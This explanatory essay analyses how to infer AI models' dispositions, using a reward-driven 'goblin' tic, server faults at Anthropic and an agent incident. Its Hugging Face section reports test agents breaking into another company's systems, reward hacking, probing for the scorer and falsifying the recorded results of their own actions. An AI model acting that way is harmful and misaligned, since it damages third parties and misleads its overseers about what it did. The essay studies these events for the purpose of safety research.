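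OpenAI found a likely source in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards some outputs more than others. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Researchers compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not, and this reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because both outputs came from the same task, a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. If there were 21, the outputs with those words scored higher in 16 of them. A reward equally likely to favour either kind of output would produce a result at least that high in about one audit in 75.

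The outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit does not show that the word itself raised the reward. But reinforcement learning makes whatever appears in a rewarded output more likely, including words that did not affect the reward.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the same weights produce every personality's replies. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, though they started much lower without them.

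OpenAI describes a second route through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Developers often take these examples from a model's own output, so rewarded replies that mention goblins can end up among them. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily, and its output may be used in the next set. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

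The measurements from training don't fit the deployed figures well. If mentions had grown in the same proportion everywhere, they would have risen about fortyfold under the default personality too, instead of by 64%. Later training may have suppressed the habit in ordinary conversations, or the measurements may have covered only part of the growth. OpenAI does not discuss the difference.

A developer can distinguish a learned disposition from an effect of the prompt by removing the instructions and checking whether the habit remains. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 approximates this test. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is good evidence of a learned disposition, which the Nerdy instructions had triggered especially strongly.

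OpenAI then masked the disposition in Codex, its coding agent, with an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so any user can remove the mask.

The investigation explains why GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.2, but each particular mention still depended on the conversation and the random draws. It does not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures.

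### Faulty servers that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, Claude's users began reporting that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that ran the company's models. Users who notice such a decline may instead conclude that the company has changed the model.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up to handle much longer texts, a feature not yet released. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the servers shared work made it more common. In the worst hour it affected 16%.

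A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

The third fault was in token selection. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but some later steps used 32 bits because this was faster on the chips. This mismatch sometimes led different steps to identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was then dropped from the list of candidates. Engineers had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes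 and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after this method, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

If the support agent loses its top token, "lookup", at temperature 1, the probability of escalation rises from 0.202 to 0.556, and the probability of denial nearly triples, from 0.019 to 0.053. At temperature zero, the agent without "lookup" escalates every case. A customer would reasonably say that the agent had become less helpful, although its weights are the same.

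Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault can also affect many people while barely changing the average success rate. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by only 0.16 points. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The errors were not independent, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next one. If they had been independent, at a rate of 0.8%, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests.

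The evidence for the token-selection fault is stronger for some models than for others. Engineers confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports consistent with the fault. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but removed the faulty code there too. Dated notes in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) show that the company was still broadening its diagnosis on 12 September, when it added Opus 3 to the affected models.

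Anthropic also denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, which would be another obvious explanation. The faults are specific enough to account for much of what users saw, but outsiders cannot check the denial. The timing also doesn't show how much each fault contributed, because both the faults and their fixes overlapped.

### The same symptoms from a change in the product

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline in quality to three changes to the products built around the models. This time, the software that ran the models was working properly.

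| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Made Claude Code seem less intelligent to users |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Made the model forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Reduced the quality of its code |

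Anthropic tested the instruction by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both performed 3% worse with the instruction. A single drop among many evaluations could be due to chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be. Because the weights stayed the same within each comparison, the drop can be attributed to the deployed system's instructions.

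Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, partly because an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most of their sessions. They were testing the same model that customers used, but as part of a different deployed system.

### Hidden common causes in deployment logs

A user who gets two bad replies in a row may infer that the model has a lasting flaw when both came from the same misconfigured server, a common cause she cannot see. An analyst with a million conversations could make the same mistake if the logs did not record which server produced each reply. Causal sufficiency fails when the logs omit a common cause, and logging more conversations then makes the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

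A hidden cause can even reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the company behind the support agent sends longer conversations to model B and the rest to model A. Customers with old claims tend to write more, and both models deny old claims more often than recent ones. Model B can then deny a larger share of claims overall, even if it is less likely than model A to deny a claim of any given age.

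| Claim | Denials by model A | Denials by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent purchase | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Old purchase | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All claims | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) | 161 of 1,000 (16.1%) |

Model B is more lenient with both kinds of claim, but it looks four times as harsh overall because it handles most of the old claims. If the logs omit each claim's age, nobody can discover this from the totals.

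Logs therefore support a claim about a model's disposition only if the analyst has recorded or ruled out the other possible causes of the difference. These include at least the model version, the route each request took, the instructions and the mix of users. When OpenAI sorted replies by personality, it accounted for the instructions but not the mix of users, because different people choose different personalities. Comparing outputs from the same training task removed that problem.

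Recording only helps with causes that somebody has thought of. Before the bug in Claude Code, few analysts would have recorded whether a conversation had been idle for an hour. Assigning customers to models at random also helps with causes nobody has thought of, because idle conversations and old claims will then divide about evenly between the models. But if model B runs on a faulty server, a random trial will show that B's customers get worse replies without showing whether the weights or the server caused this. To find out, the company would have to run both models on the same servers.

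None of this requires a record of the random draws. A fresh draw does not influence which model handles a claim, so it adds noise to the comparison without biasing it. An analyst can therefore satisfy causal sufficiency without knowing a sufficient cause of any single denial. A log with every seed could be enough to reproduce each denial, but she could still draw the wrong conclusion about the two models if the log did not record which claims were old.

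### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not serving customers and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Investigators wanted to know why the agents had attacked another company.

The early explanation was that the agents were looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and cited OpenAI's view that they had no malicious intent. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident likewise described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. It called this *reward hacking*, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

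METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same month, instead concludes that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test's scorer worked. METR had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label every reason the agents expressed.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
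| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in the hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The two accounts therefore differ less over which motives were present than over which was the main one. The AI analysts judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want a record of an earlier attempt because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had graded one.

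The agents' behaviour before the attack is better evidence for METR's account. They had already worked out the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Agents seeking only the answers would have had little reason to continue, but this belief gave them a good one. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. We therefore have to cite their false belief to explain why they carried on.

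METR acknowledges the uncertainty in its figures. Its staff did not check the labels in detail. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

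The records had gaps, and in at least 96 of them agents had falsified the results of some of their actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR looked for agents planning to disguise their written reasoning and found none, which is some reason to think the reasoning was sincere. But an agent can be sincere and still wrong about what drove its action, as the resampled blackmail traces showed. Restarting the runs would have been a better test, but METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

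### Why those agents, and how often it would happen

Motives explain why agents joined the attack once they had the opportunity, but not why only some agents had it. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they organised the attack. By the same calculation as for the goblins, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

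This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed. The effect may have been partly indirect, because hard tasks take longer and agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. An unsolved task is also not quite the same as an impossible one. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, but agents could sometimes get a correct answer another way.

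The board makes it hard to infer an agent's propensity to attack from the number of attackers. About 700 agents took part, but their decisions were not independent. Among the agents on the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them reported a breakthrough. That report was a common cause of hundreds of decisions, so the higher rate applies to agents that could read each other's messages and is weak evidence of what one of them would have done alone.

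After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If this result holds, a rate measured in the research setting would greatly overstate the risk in those products. But the withdrawn model may not have been among those tested, and if the behaviour was common to begin with, it could still happen too often after a hundredfold reduction.

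OpenAI also looked for causes in training. It reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common over the training runs, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. As with the goblins, a reward may have strengthened a habit that then appeared elsewhere. The rising trend is weaker evidence of this than the goblin audit, because the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more opportunities to cheat.

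### What developers' own reports cannot establish

A company can investigate only the problems somebody notices, and it decides which investigations to publish. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail about its servers. We therefore cannot infer from published cases how common such failures are, or whether the ones developers explain are typical.

Readers also have to trust the company on the points where it has most to lose, such as Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality under load and OpenAI's claim that its product safeguards would have flagged the attack. Both may be true, but the logs needed to check them are private. Outside investigators can help only as far as their terms with the company allow. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that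 OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The terms excluded the questions most relevant to disposition. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

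Even investigators with full access need to test an after-the-fact explanation on new cases. OpenAI has removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. If the explanation is right, a model trained from the start without that reward or the affected examples should mention goblins much less often, even when a user asks it to be nerdy.
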